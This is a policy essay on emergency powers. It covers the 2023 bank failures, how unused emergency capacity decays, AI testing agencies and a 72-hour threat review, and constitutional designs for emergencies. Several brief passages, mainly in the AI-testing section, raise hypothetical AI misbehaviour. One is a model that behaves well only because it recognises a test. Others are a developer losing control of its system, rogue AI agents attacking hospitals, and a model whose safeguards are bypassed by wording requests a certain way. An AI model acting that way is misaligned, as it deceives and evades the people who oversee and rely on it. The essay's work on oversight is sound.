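On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money. They took out over $40 billion on Thursday and were set to take another $100 billion on Friday, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). California's regulator closed the bank that day and appointed the FDIC as receiver.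 New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on Sunday.

The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means uninsured depositors take losses. A 1991 law allows an exception when following that rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend the exception in writing, and the treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2024). On Sunday, March 12, 2023, both boards voted unanimously to recommend the exception for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it that evening.

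The FDIC then protected every deposit. The Fed also offered one-year loans to banks across the country, because many of them held bonds that had lost value. The Government Accountability Office later found that the exception probably helped prevent further instability. Conditions worsened sharply at first, but most appeared to stabilize by the end of the month.

Protecting the uninsured depositors cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The FDIC recovers this through a special charge on banks rather than directly from taxpayers, and exempts banks with less than $5 billion in assets. The estimate rose from $16.3 billion in late 2023 to $19.2 billion in March 2024 and has since fallen. The final figure depends on what the FDIC earns from the failed banks' remaining assets.

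Silicon Valley Bank filed its first living will in 2022, giving the FDIC several ways to resolve the bank, including a sale of the whole business. When the bank failed, the FDIC resolved it through receivership and a bridge bank, and sold much of it to First Citizens two weeks later. Shareholders were not rescued. Zhang argues that regulators discarded the plan and could have used Title II instead. But Title II excludes insured banks, as the inspector general points out, so officials could at most have considered it for the parent company, which filed for bankruptcy the month the bank failed.

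The episode shows that officials were unwilling to let uninsured depositors take losses in a panic. The difficulty of activating Title II can't explain that, since the exception requires almost the same votes and signatures. But officials had used the exception in 2008 and knew that a full guarantee would calm depositors immediately. When First Republic failed seven weeks later, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase without using the exception.

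### Credit Suisse and the plan that was ready

Switzerland had a much better chance to use its prepared tool. Credit Suisse was one of the 30 banks on the FSB's global list, and its regulator, FINMA, had been preparing for its failure since summer 2022. Officials valued the bank twice for a possible bail-in. They brought the SEC into the bank's crisis management group because American investors held many of its bonds. By March 2023 they could have carried out a takeover at five days' notice, and on Saturday, March 18, foreign regulators received nearly final drafts of the legal documents.

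Under the plan, FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders, turned more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds into shares and replaced the management. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators require.

On Sunday the government instead announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse. An emergency ordinance took away the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 250 billion francs in loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Holders of its riskiest bonds, known as AT1 bonds, lost about 16 billion francs, although bondholders normally lose money only after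 shareholders have lost everything.

FINMA (2023) defended the sale as the fastest way to stabilize the bank, and a less risky one than a bail-in. Swiss officials feared that a bail-in so soon after the American failures would frighten investors in other banks. The bail-in plan also had a legal weakness, because turning the bonds into shares counted as a sale of securities under US law, and SEC staff thought the bank would struggle to prepare the required disclosures over a weekend.

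A more basic problem was that the plan supplied capital, which Credit Suisse already had. The bank remained well capitalized until the end and failed because customers lost confidence in its managers, according to the Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023). Even a well-capitalized bank needs cash if its customers keep leaving. The Swiss government had drafted a law to allow lending to a bank in resolution, but parliament had not passed it, so the plan lacked an essential part. The expert group found that a bail-in, nationalization and the sale to UBS would therefore all have required emergency law.

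The sale kept customers from leaving and calmed markets. UBS gave up the government's guarantee against losses in August 2023. By then the state had earned 200 million francs from its guarantees, which also covered part of the central bank's loans. But UBS is now Switzerland's only global bank, and its balance sheet is about twice the size of the country's economy. If it fails, there will be no other large Swiss bank to buy it.

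### Banco Popular, where officials used the tool

Six years earlier, the Single Resolution Board, a European Union agency, had used its power to resolve a failing bank for the first time. Banco Popular was Spain's sixth-largest bank, with about €147 billion in assets, and by June 2017 depositors were quickly withdrawing their money. On June 6 the European Central Bank declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and the Board sold it to Santander for one euro before markets opened the next morning. Shareholders and the holders of about €2 billion of subordinated bonds lost their whole investment, while depositors and senior bondholders lost nothing and governments provided no capital.

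The board was working from its adviser's estimate that the bank could be worth anything from €1.3 billion to minus €8.2 billion. The board's plan had assumed a bail-in, but officials chose a sale because it would stop the run sooner. They could do this partly because Popular had spent weeks looking for a buyer, so interested banks had already seen its books. Investors brought many lawsuits, and an EU court rejected the first group in 2022.

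Popular and Credit Suisse were both sold to a domestic rival, but in Spain the shareholders lost their money before the bondholders did. Existing law let the European board combine the write-offs with a sale. The Swiss had ruled out planning for a sale within resolution because Credit Suisse was so large and complex. This suggests officials will use an untried tool if it offers a quick and simple result. But Popular was also a much easier case, since it operated mainly in Spain and Portugal, had far fewer bonds to write off, and had a willing buyer.

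In a smaller case in March 2023, the Bank of England used its resolution powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for one pound, also before markets opened.

### Did the preparation fail?

Zhang's answer is that it did, because regulators in a panic won't risk a tool that nobody has tried. A simple calculation shows why this can be rational. Suppose a full guarantee would certainly cost $20 billion. An orderly takeover would cost $5 billion if it worked, but $200 billion if it set off a wider panic. If officials put the chance of that panic at 10 percent, the takeover's expected cost is

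0.9 × $5 billion + 0.1 × $200 billion = $24.5 billion

and the guarantee is cheaper. If practice cut the chance of a panic to 5 percent, the expected cost would fall to $14.75 billion and the takeover would be the better choice. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 7.7 percent. The calculation also leaves out a cost that falls on later officials, which is that every rescue gives depositors and investors less reason to care how much risk a bank takes.

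Zhang offers some evidence that practice helps. The Fed took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs during the 2008 crisis, but only two months to set up thirteen at the start of the pandemic, because its staff could reuse the earlier designs. Zhang therefore wants Congress to extend the resolution regime to smaller companies, perhaps those with $25 billion in assets, so that regulators can learn when less is at stake.

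Officials can't practice Title II takeovers on a $25 billion company, mainly because they would have to find that its failure threatened the financial stability of the United States, which would rarely be true. Title II has no minimum size, and the current $250 billion threshold applies to living wills. To allow practice on smaller companies, Congress would have to weaken that requirement about financial stability. The FDIC would gain experience, but the power would no longer be only for emergencies.

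The FSB was more favorable, concluding that preparation had given the Swiss a workable alternative to the sale. FINMA's chief executive, Urban Angehrn (2023), likewise said that the authorities had options that "simply did not exist ten years ago". The FSB wrote the international standards it was assessing and prepared its report with the regulators involved, so its approval of the overall framework is weak evidence. The report's details are more persuasive. Work on the bank's structure, valuation and cash reporting helped officials manage the crisis. The unpassed bill on emergency lending let the government put a backstop into force within days. FINMA was also ready to impose the bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks failed, so the government did not have to accept whatever terms UBS demanded.

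None of this proves that the plan would have worked. The Swiss expert group called that an open question, and Agustín Carstens, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, judged the American and Swiss frameworks' performance "mixed", according to GRIP's *How recent bank failures provide lessons for crisis management*. There is fairly good evidence that planning gave officials information and choices, but much weaker evidence that it convinced investors that governments would let a giant bank's creditors take losses. Investors have less reason to believe this after 2023.

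### Changes in 2025 and 2026

European governments have mostly tried to fill the gaps these failures exposed. A British law of 2025 lets the Bank of England recapitalize a small failed bank with money from an industry-funded scheme, in case no buyer like HSBC appears. In June 2025, EU negotiators agreed to make resolution easier to use for small and medium-sized banks, which could also give officials more practice.

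The same month, the Swiss government proposed requiring UBS to fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital, which would require about $26 billion more. That October, a Swiss court ruled that FINMA had lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. FINMA and UBS appealed. One risk of improvising is that disputes over who should have borne the losses can continue for years after the crisis.

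American regulators have eased the requirements. In April 2025 the FDIC stopped asking large insured banks to plan around a hypothetical failure and asked instead for the information it would need to sell them quickly. This is a sensible response to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which happened too fast for a long strategy document to be much help. In November, regulators eased a capital rule for the largest banks, which also reduced the amount of loss-absorbing debt they must have. Congress has since required that when a bank fails, its regulator must report on how it supervised the bank.

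The FDIC has also lost many of the people who would carry out a takeover. Its resolution division lost 22 percent of its workforce in 2025, and 28 percent of those who remained could retire in 2026, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The division that plans for the largest and most complex firms lost more than 20 percent of its staff, with heavy losses in the branch that prepares for their failure.

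## Staff, money and information while a power is idle

The FDIC lost many of its resolution staff in 2025 even though it takes over failed banks in most years. An agency whose emergency may not come for decades is at even greater risk of losing staff. Suppose the invented country passes its AI Emergency Restrictions Act and then has six years without an emergency. In the second year, two of the testing institute's best engineers leave for AI companies at four times the pay. In the third, the finance ministry cuts the institute's budget because nothing has happened, so the institute cancels its annual exercise. By the fifth, half the phone numbers in the emergency plan are wrong. Under the plan, officials would also call the developer's own data center, although the developer now runs its models on rented computers in four countries. The minister still has the same legal power but is much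 less likely to use it well.

Each loss makes the others harder to notice. The engineers who left would have spotted that the plan was out of date, and without an exercise the institute can't show the finance ministry what harm the cut has done. Each kind of decay has remedies, but they have weaknesses.

| What decays | Remedy | Weakness of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A protected fund that lasts several years | The legislature can leave it empty |
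| Staff | Better pay, and reservists from universities, firms and other agencies | Reservists from AI firms have conflicts of interest, and their employers need them in the same crisis |
| Plans and contacts | Regular exercises with published findings | Officials can hold the exercise and ignore the findings |
| Knowledge of the technology | A standing duty on firms to report new models and incidents | The reports are useless if nobody has time to read them |
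| Skill | Small routine uses, such as demands for records | An emergency power can turn into ordinary policy |

Congress left the federal public-health emergency fund almost empty. Powers in routine use have a better record than idle ones, as the Pentagon's rated orders show. Most of the evidence on stockpiles and exercises comes from pandemic planning.

### The masks that nobody replaced

The US Strategic National Stockpile had its own budget and warehouses, but it still ran short in the 2020 pandemic. It dates from 1999 and holds drugs, vaccines and equipment for health emergencies. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, it sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out small particles, and the government never replaced most of them. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million usable ones, little more than a day's supply at the rate of 3.5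 billion a year that HHS estimated a severe pandemic could require.

Congress was cutting spending in the early 2010s, so the stockpile's managers gave priority to products that hospitals don't normally buy. Anthrax vaccine took close to half of the stockpile's budget in many of those years. Hospitals buy masks all the time, so it seemed safe to assume that manufacturers could supply more. That assumption works when only one region has an emergency, but in early 2020 every country wanted masks at once, and China, which made about half of the world's supply, needed its own.

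More than 2,000 ventilators in the stockpile were also out of service when the pandemic began, after a maintenance contract lapsed in the summer of 2019. One county in Alabama received thousands of masks with dry rot. Managers can avoid some of this waste by selling masks to hospitals before they expire and using the money to buy new ones. These small, routine sales also require staff to open the boxes regularly.

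### Exercises that found the right problems

The United States and Britain both rehearsed a pandemic in the years before Covid-19. The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travelers bring a new flu virus from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. Participants were unsure whether HHS or FEMA was in charge. States did not know how to request supplies, federal agencies lacked money for the response, and American factories could not make enough masks and drugs.

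A draft report marked not for disclosure set out these findings in October 2019. Five months later, during the real pandemic, the White House moved the lead from HHS to FEMA while states were bidding against one another for masks. The government could not have built mask factories in five months, but it could have decided which agency would be in charge.

In October 2016, more than three years before Covid-19 reached Britain, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic that could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The report on the exercise concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had fully dealt with only eight of them by June 2020. The government had moved many of the responsible staff to planning for a no-deal exit from the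 European Union. It did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

If ministers had published the report in 2017, members of Parliament and hospital managers could have asked each year what had happened to the other recommendations. That might have helped, but publication alone is a fairly weak remedy. The FDIC, for example, left some of its inspector general's published recommendations open past its own deadline.

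The government did use one result of Cygnus, an emergency bill for a flu pandemic that officials had drafted. The bill became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Having a draft ready saved time in March 2020, when Parliament passed the act within a week.

Both exercises also assumed influenza. British planners expected a flu virus to spread too fast to contain, so they had done little to prepare for mass testing and contact tracing. South Korea was better prepared. After 38 people died there in a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, the country changed its law to let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 its health officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia brought from China, and by early February they had approved a commercial Covid test. The exercise was only part of the reason, because the memory of MERS had also kept money and attention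 on the problem.

### A European law that waited twenty years

The European Union's Temporary Protection Directive went unused for two decades and then worked within days. Governments adopted it in July 2001, after the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo drove millions of people from their homes. It lets a large group of refugees live and work in the EU and use its schools and health services without each person going through an asylum case. The European Commission must propose activating it, and a qualified majority of member governments must agree that there is a "mass influx" of displaced people.

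Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The Commission proposed protection on March 2, ministers agreed the next day, and it took effect on March 4. More than four million people have since received it.

The directive had gone unused in earlier emergencies. Italy and Malta wanted to use it in 2011, when people were fleeing unrest in North Africa. Members of the European Parliament called for it in 2015, when more than a million people arrived, many of them from Syria. But the directive gives no number for a mass influx, so governments could deny that there was one. Many governments feared that activation would attract more people, and they could not agree on which countries should take them. In September 2020 the Commission proposed repealing the law. Governments agreed to activate it in 2022 because they wanted to support Ukraine, and because Poland and Hungary, which had resisted taking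 refugees in 2015, now had them at their own borders. Ukrainians could also already enter the EU without a visa, so refusing to activate the directive would not have kept them out.

The directive survived neglect better than the American masks did because it needed little special equipment. Member states had long since written it into national law, and the people it protected used schools, clinics and job offices that were already operating. Comparing registrations across countries did require a new platform, which the Commission did not launch until the end of May. Before then, governments had trouble telling whether someone had registered in two countries. A power to shut down AI systems would depend much more on specialists and tools that governments don't otherwise keep.

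### The people who would test the model

In the United States, much of the technical work in an AI emergency would probably fall to a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. The office, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In July, Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) put its staff at roughly 30. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that some staff had left and that the center had no permanent leader.

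CAISI's budget has stayed flat while its work has grown. The center received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In that time, AI models became able to carry out large cyberattacks mostly on their own. The think tank IFP has estimated what the center would need to complete all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI plan, and funding proposals now vary widely.

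| Yearly amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus part of a loan from a federal technology fund |
| $20 million | The amount in a House bill, H.R. 9363 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited center that runs basic tests |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped center |
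| Near $100 million | What the House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need |

IFP has an interest in a high estimate because it wants the center to grow, but its assumptions are easy to check. It estimates that one employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, based on a salary of $195,200. At that rate, thirty employees would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than the whole appropriation, before any spending on computing or outside experts. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the bill's figure to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need.

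Britain spends far more than the United States. Its AI Security Institute reports £66 million in funding each financial year, long-term funding commitments, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. ABC News puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does.

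Money does not fully solve the staffing problem, because AI companies can always pay more. Employees below the top level at the British institute earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many gave up pay packages worth millions, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some call the job a "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, used the same phrase when he told Congress that the American center should recruit talented people for limited terms. Short terms make it easier to hire good people and bring in recent knowledge of the technology. But staff keep leaving, so the agency has to write down what they know and keep former employees on a reserve list.

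The American center has had trouble keeping even its directors. In April 2026 one was hired and fired within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of the center's parent agency took over as acting director. Then Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In an emergency, the move could help by putting people who understand the tests next to those who decide. But three people are about a tenth of the center's staff of 30, and test results may carry less weight if the testers work for the officials who want to issue or avoid an order.

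The center has also stopped publishing its research. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered the center to stop. Outside researchers can't correct errors in tests they never see, and the center would rely on those tests in an emergency. Secrecy is still sensible for some findings, such as a working method of attack, and the British institute also keeps much of its research private.

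### Judging an alarm in 72 hours

Rasser proposes a new agency, built on the center, that could open a 72-hour review of an acute threat and then issue a temporary order, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days. Developers test their own products for months, so nobody could fully evaluate an unfamiliar model in three days. Rasser answers that the agency would only check a specific claim against results it already had.

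Suppose a researcher tells the invented country's testing institute on a Monday that a model will help users attack water systems if they word their requests a certain way. The institute must first reproduce the result, so it needs access to the exact version of the model the public is using. It also needs a water engineer, with a security clearance if necessary, who can tell whether the model's advice would work. If the institute has to negotiate access or start a background check on Monday, it will probably still be waiting on Thursday.

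Earlier test results show how much the discovery matters. If the model did badly at such attacks even with its safeguards switched off, getting around the safeguards adds little danger. If a rival model that anyone can download gives the same help, shutting this one down will prevent little harm. The institute also needs to know whether the developer can block the requests, so it needs the phone number of an on-duty engineer and a way to test the fix. Before ordering a shutdown, the minister would also want a plan for winding the model down, similar to a bank's living will.

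Rasser cites more than 40 evaluations by the American center, and its agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, as evidence that this approach works. They show that the center has useful results on file, but they don't show that it can reach a sound judgment in 72 hours. The New York Times reports that the British institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. That is fast, but it is still twice as long as 72 hours, and the institute is much larger than the center and may have started work before the announcement.

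Old test results also lose value quickly, because a new version of a model may have abilities that the last one lacked. An agency that saves money on testing may underestimate what either version can do. In July the British institute warned that cheaper tests can understate a model's cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). IFP notes that testers must try many setups to find a model's best performance and read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning. Test suites can last for years, so an agency can build them early and later move staff to running them.

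A three-day review suits a claim about misuse better than a claim that a model is escaping its developer's control. Testers can check a misuse claim by trying the suspicious request. But there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, and a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test. To judge a loss-of-control claim, an agency would want to know how the developer trained the model. The British institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers are not told how top models are trained, so even the best-funded testers may lack the information they would need most.

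Wasil and colleagues suggest several ways to gather such information before a crisis. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies, place auditors inside the companies and staff a hotline with people who can recognize an AI emergency. In their scenario of a company losing control of its AI system, worried employees don't know whom in government to call. A hotline would be cheap, but with 30 people it is hard to guarantee that someone competent will answer in the middle of the night. They also want regular drills and written plans that list the warning signs that should trigger a response.

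The government also has to give its own agencies access. IFP reports that the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still could not use Mythos weeks after its release. Agencies could agree on access in advance at little cost, then run a small exercise to check that the agreement works.

### When upkeep pays

Whether all this is worth the money depends on how likely an emergency is and how much preparation would help. Let *e* be the chance of an emergency in a given year, *d* the amount by which preparation raises the chance of handling it well, *L* the loss that a good response avoids, and *K* the yearly cost of upkeep. Upkeep pays when

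*e* × *d* × *L* > *K*

The $84 million estimate for a fully equipped center can serve as *K*. If a good response would avoid $20 billion in damage, and preparation raises the chance of a good response from 40 percent to 60 percent, preparation is worth 0.2 × $20 billion, or $4 billion, per emergency. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of an emergency is above 84 / 4,000, or 2.1 percent, which is about one emergency every 48 years.

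A smaller budget isn't necessarily better value. If the $26 million center raised the chance of a good response by only 5 percentage points, it would need a 2.6 percent chance of an emergency to break even. There is little evidence about the true value of *d*, which depends on more than the agency's skill. If ministers ignored the agency's advice half the time, the improvement would fall from 20 points to 10, and the fully equipped center would need a 4.2 percent chance of an emergency to break even.

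If the yearly chance of an emergency is 3 percent, preparation saves an average of $120 million a year and costs $84 million, so the legislature should keep paying. But there is a 74 percent chance of no emergency in the first ten years. In that case, the legislature will have spent $840 million before the preparation has saved anything, and the agency's budget will be easy to cut.

The agency is safer if its work is also useful in ordinary years. The same staff and tests could help the government decide which AI systems to buy, or find security flaws before criminals do. If this work were worth $40 million a year, emergencies would have to justify only the other $44 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 1.1 percent.

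## Public consent to a power that is rarely used

Staff and drills keep an idle power usable, but the public also has to accept its use. When officials activate an old power, many of the people it affects will have had no say in creating it.

The main argument for seeking consent early is fairness. Before an emergency, legislators don't know which towns or groups a power will hurt, or which party will hold it, so they have reason to write rules they would accept whether they held the power or were subject to it. In a panic, they already know who will be hurt and who will be in charge. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, with one senator opposed. By then, everyone could guess which minorities the police would investigate first. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) argues that deliberately designing emergency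 rules may be the best defense against a cycle in which each attack produces harsher permanent laws.

This argument applies only partly to AI. A handful of companies train the most capable models, so legislators writing a shutdown power today know quite well which firms it will burden. They know less about which hospitals or workers would lose a service, and very little about who will be in government when the power is used.

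That last uncertainty is also the main argument against granting powers early. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president rule by emergency decree, partly to help the new democracy survive revolts. From 1930 President Paul von Hindenburg used this power to govern without a parliamentary majority, and in February 1933 he signed a decree for Hitler's government that suspended civil liberties. In 1944, when the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling's principle would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of need. A legislature can reduce this danger by asking for consent again at intervals, so that each new government must obtain it.

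### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, designed the best-known scheme of this kind for terrorist attacks. He thinks that such attacks seldom threaten a state's survival, but that a government must be able to reassure a frightened public by acting to prevent a second strike. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only after an actual attack and only briefly. Each extension would need a larger majority in the legislature.

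| Period | Votes needed in a 100-member chamber |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | None |
| Next two or three months | 51 |
| Next two months | 60 |
| Next two months | 70 |
| Every two months after that | 80 |

After six or seven months, 21 members could end the emergency. Ackerman expects that a president who will later need the opposition's votes will use the powers more gently from the start. The president couldn't escape the rule by letting an emergency lapse and declaring a new one, because the required majority would fall only as slowly as it had risen. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the oversight committees and see all the documents. After the emergency, an inquest with an opposition majority would publish a report within a year.

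The scheme depends on enough legislators being willing to vote against renewal. Ackerman points out that 115 members of the House, about 26 percent, had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of the issues it scored. That many members would be enough to block a renewal at the highest voting threshold.

But the majority required to renew the powers rises with time, whether or not the danger has fallen. If copies of a rogue AI agent were still attacking hospitals in the eighth month, 21 senators could end the government's powers by voting against renewal, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman could answer that a real and continuing danger would easily win 80 votes, but the Defense Production Act's lapse during a budget fight in 2025 suggests otherwise. He concedes that a constitutional amendment has no chance in the United States and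 proposes an ordinary statute instead. Congress could repeal that statute by simple majority in the next panic, although it would have to do so openly.

Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorism, and it is also unclear how well it fits AI. He would put fewer political checks on the response to floods and epidemics, because officials have little reason to treat the people they burden as enemies. An AI accident looks more like a flood than like terrorism. But political checks matter more if the developer has quarreled with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in 2026.

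### Breaking the law openly

Oren Gross, another law professor, would rather keep emergency powers out of the law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that an official who sees no lawful way to prevent a catastrophe should break the law, admit it publicly and let the public judge. The legislature could then approve the act, or prosecutors could charge the official. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861 when he asked Congress to ratify measures he had already taken. Gross thinks this keeps ordinary law free of exceptions that later spread. It should also make officials careful, since they can't be sure of forgiveness.

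The public may still be frightened when it judges what an official did in an emergency, and may never learn everything the official did. AI raises a more practical problem, because a minister can't switch off a model without a developer or cloud company to carry out the order. A company with no legal duty to obey might refuse, and if it complied, its customers could sue. Officials therefore need a law that these companies can rely on when they follow an emergency order. Gross's demand for a public explanation is still worth keeping, and a statute can require one.

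### Deferring to the executive

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because it has more information and can act faster, and because a judge who blocks a necessary measure can do great harm. They also doubt that emergency powers keep growing from one crisis to the next, and think that politics restrains leaders better than courts do. State legislatures' cuts to health officials' powers after Covid-19 partly support their view, though some cuts removed tools that a worse epidemic would require.

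The case for judicial deference to the executive is strongest in the first days of a crisis. A few months later, judges have time to read the evidence, and the executive's advantage in speed no longer matters. Deference also assumes that the executive uses its better information, but Canada's cabinet did not wait for its own experts' assessment in 2022. Ministers have less reason to wait if judges accept whatever the government concludes.

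### The Roman dictator

In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino take a model from the Roman republic. When the Senate saw a grave danger, it advised the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. The dictator had very wide powers for at most six months and could not appoint himself, so the people who declared the emergency did not gain the emergency powers. A modern country could get the same protection by having the legislature declare an emergency and the executive respond to it.

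Ackerman objects that it would be odd to replace an experienced leader with a temporary dictator at the worst moment. But a country can separate the two jobs without replacing anyone. A better objection is that the separation may be only formal, because a prime minister usually controls the majority in parliament, and a president can pressure an agency whose budget and director depend on the White House.

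The Roman dictatorship also lost its time limit after long disuse. The Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years after 202 BC, so people knew the title, but nobody alive had seen the old limits in use. Sulla, a general who had won a civil war, then revived the office without the six-month limit, and Julius Caesar later held it for life.

The invented country's AI Emergency Restrictions Act follows the Roman model only partly. The head of the testing institute must confirm the facts, but the minister both declares the emergency and issues the orders. The Act would follow the model more closely if the institute declared the emergency, provided its head could refuse the minister without losing the job.

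### Emergencies in 137 countries

About 90 percent of national constitutions have rules for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) scores the powers these rules give on a six-element index and sorts the constitutions into six groups. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) examines when governments declare emergencies. At least 137 countries had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

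Governments declared emergencies over natural disasters more often where the constitution made it easier to do so, but the same was not true for political turmoil. A plausible explanation is that a government facing an uprising wants emergency powers badly enough to meet whatever conditions the constitution sets. If so, a demanding procedure mostly discourages declarations over natural disasters, which are less worrying. Turmoil was more likely to lead to a declaration during an economic crisis.

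There is less direct evidence on whether greater powers tempt governments to declare emergencies. But Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

Broader emergency powers may also go with more lawbreaking by governments. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identifies 115 of 853 declared emergencies, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Emergencies declared over domestic events were more often unlawful where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring one. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) reports that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were instead substantially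 more likely in democracies, and that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk.

Emergencies were more often unconstitutional where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them, which seems to count against such checks. This may be partly because requiring approval adds a rule that governments can break. If a government ignores the second chamber, a court can at least identify a clear violation.

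These studies compare countries that differ in many other ways and that choose their own constitutions, so the patterns don't prove that a particular rule causes abuse. They also examine constitutions, while Canada and the United States rely mainly on ordinary statutes for emergency powers. The results still give drafters some reason to keep the list of grounds short, and little reason to think that a difficult procedure alone will stop a determined government.

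### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the War Measures Act. The government had used the older law in both world wars and in October 1970, when Quebec separatists kidnapped two officials and police arrested hundreds of people. Under that law, the cabinet's proclamation was conclusive evidence that a war, invasion or insurrection existed, so no court could question it.

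The new act covers four kinds of emergency and gives each its own time limit, from 30 days for threats to public order to 120 days for war. Ackerman called this a legal breakthrough. To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there is a threat to Canada's security, as the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) defines it
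- the situation is urgent, temporary and critical, and seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety
- the provinces lack the capacity or authority to deal with it
- no other federal law can deal with it effectively

The first draft had let the cabinet act on its "opinion". Parliament substituted "reasonable grounds" so that people could challenge a declaration in court.

No government used Canada's Emergencies Act for 34 years. On January 28, 2022, protesters in hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa to oppose vaccine rules for truck drivers and other Covid restrictions. They blocked the streets around Parliament, and other protesters blocked several border crossings. On February 14, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency under the act. It banned certain gatherings, authorized officials to compel tow-truck operators to help, and ordered banks to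 freeze the accounts of people taking part. Banks froze about 257 accounts. Between February 17 and 21, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency on February 21, but the government ended it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

### The inquiry and the courts

The act requires a public inquiry after every emergency. Judge Paul Rouleau led this inquiry. His commission interviewed 139 people and reviewed more than 85,000 documents, according to the Government of Canada, and heard public testimony from Trudeau and eight other ministers.

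In February 2023, Rouleau concluded "with reluctance" that the cabinet had met the act's "very high threshold", CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds* reported. He thought the record as a whole gave ministers reasonable grounds to fear serious violence. But he did not consider the factual basis "overwhelming" and accepted that reasonable people could disagree, according to CPAC's *The Commission's Report*. He also blamed policing failures and politicians at every level for letting the protests reach that point.

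The Federal Court reached the opposite result in January 2024. Justice Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency, because the police could have dealt with the protests under existing laws. He admitted that he had first leaned toward the government's side, and that he might have agreed to use the act if he had been in the ministers' place.

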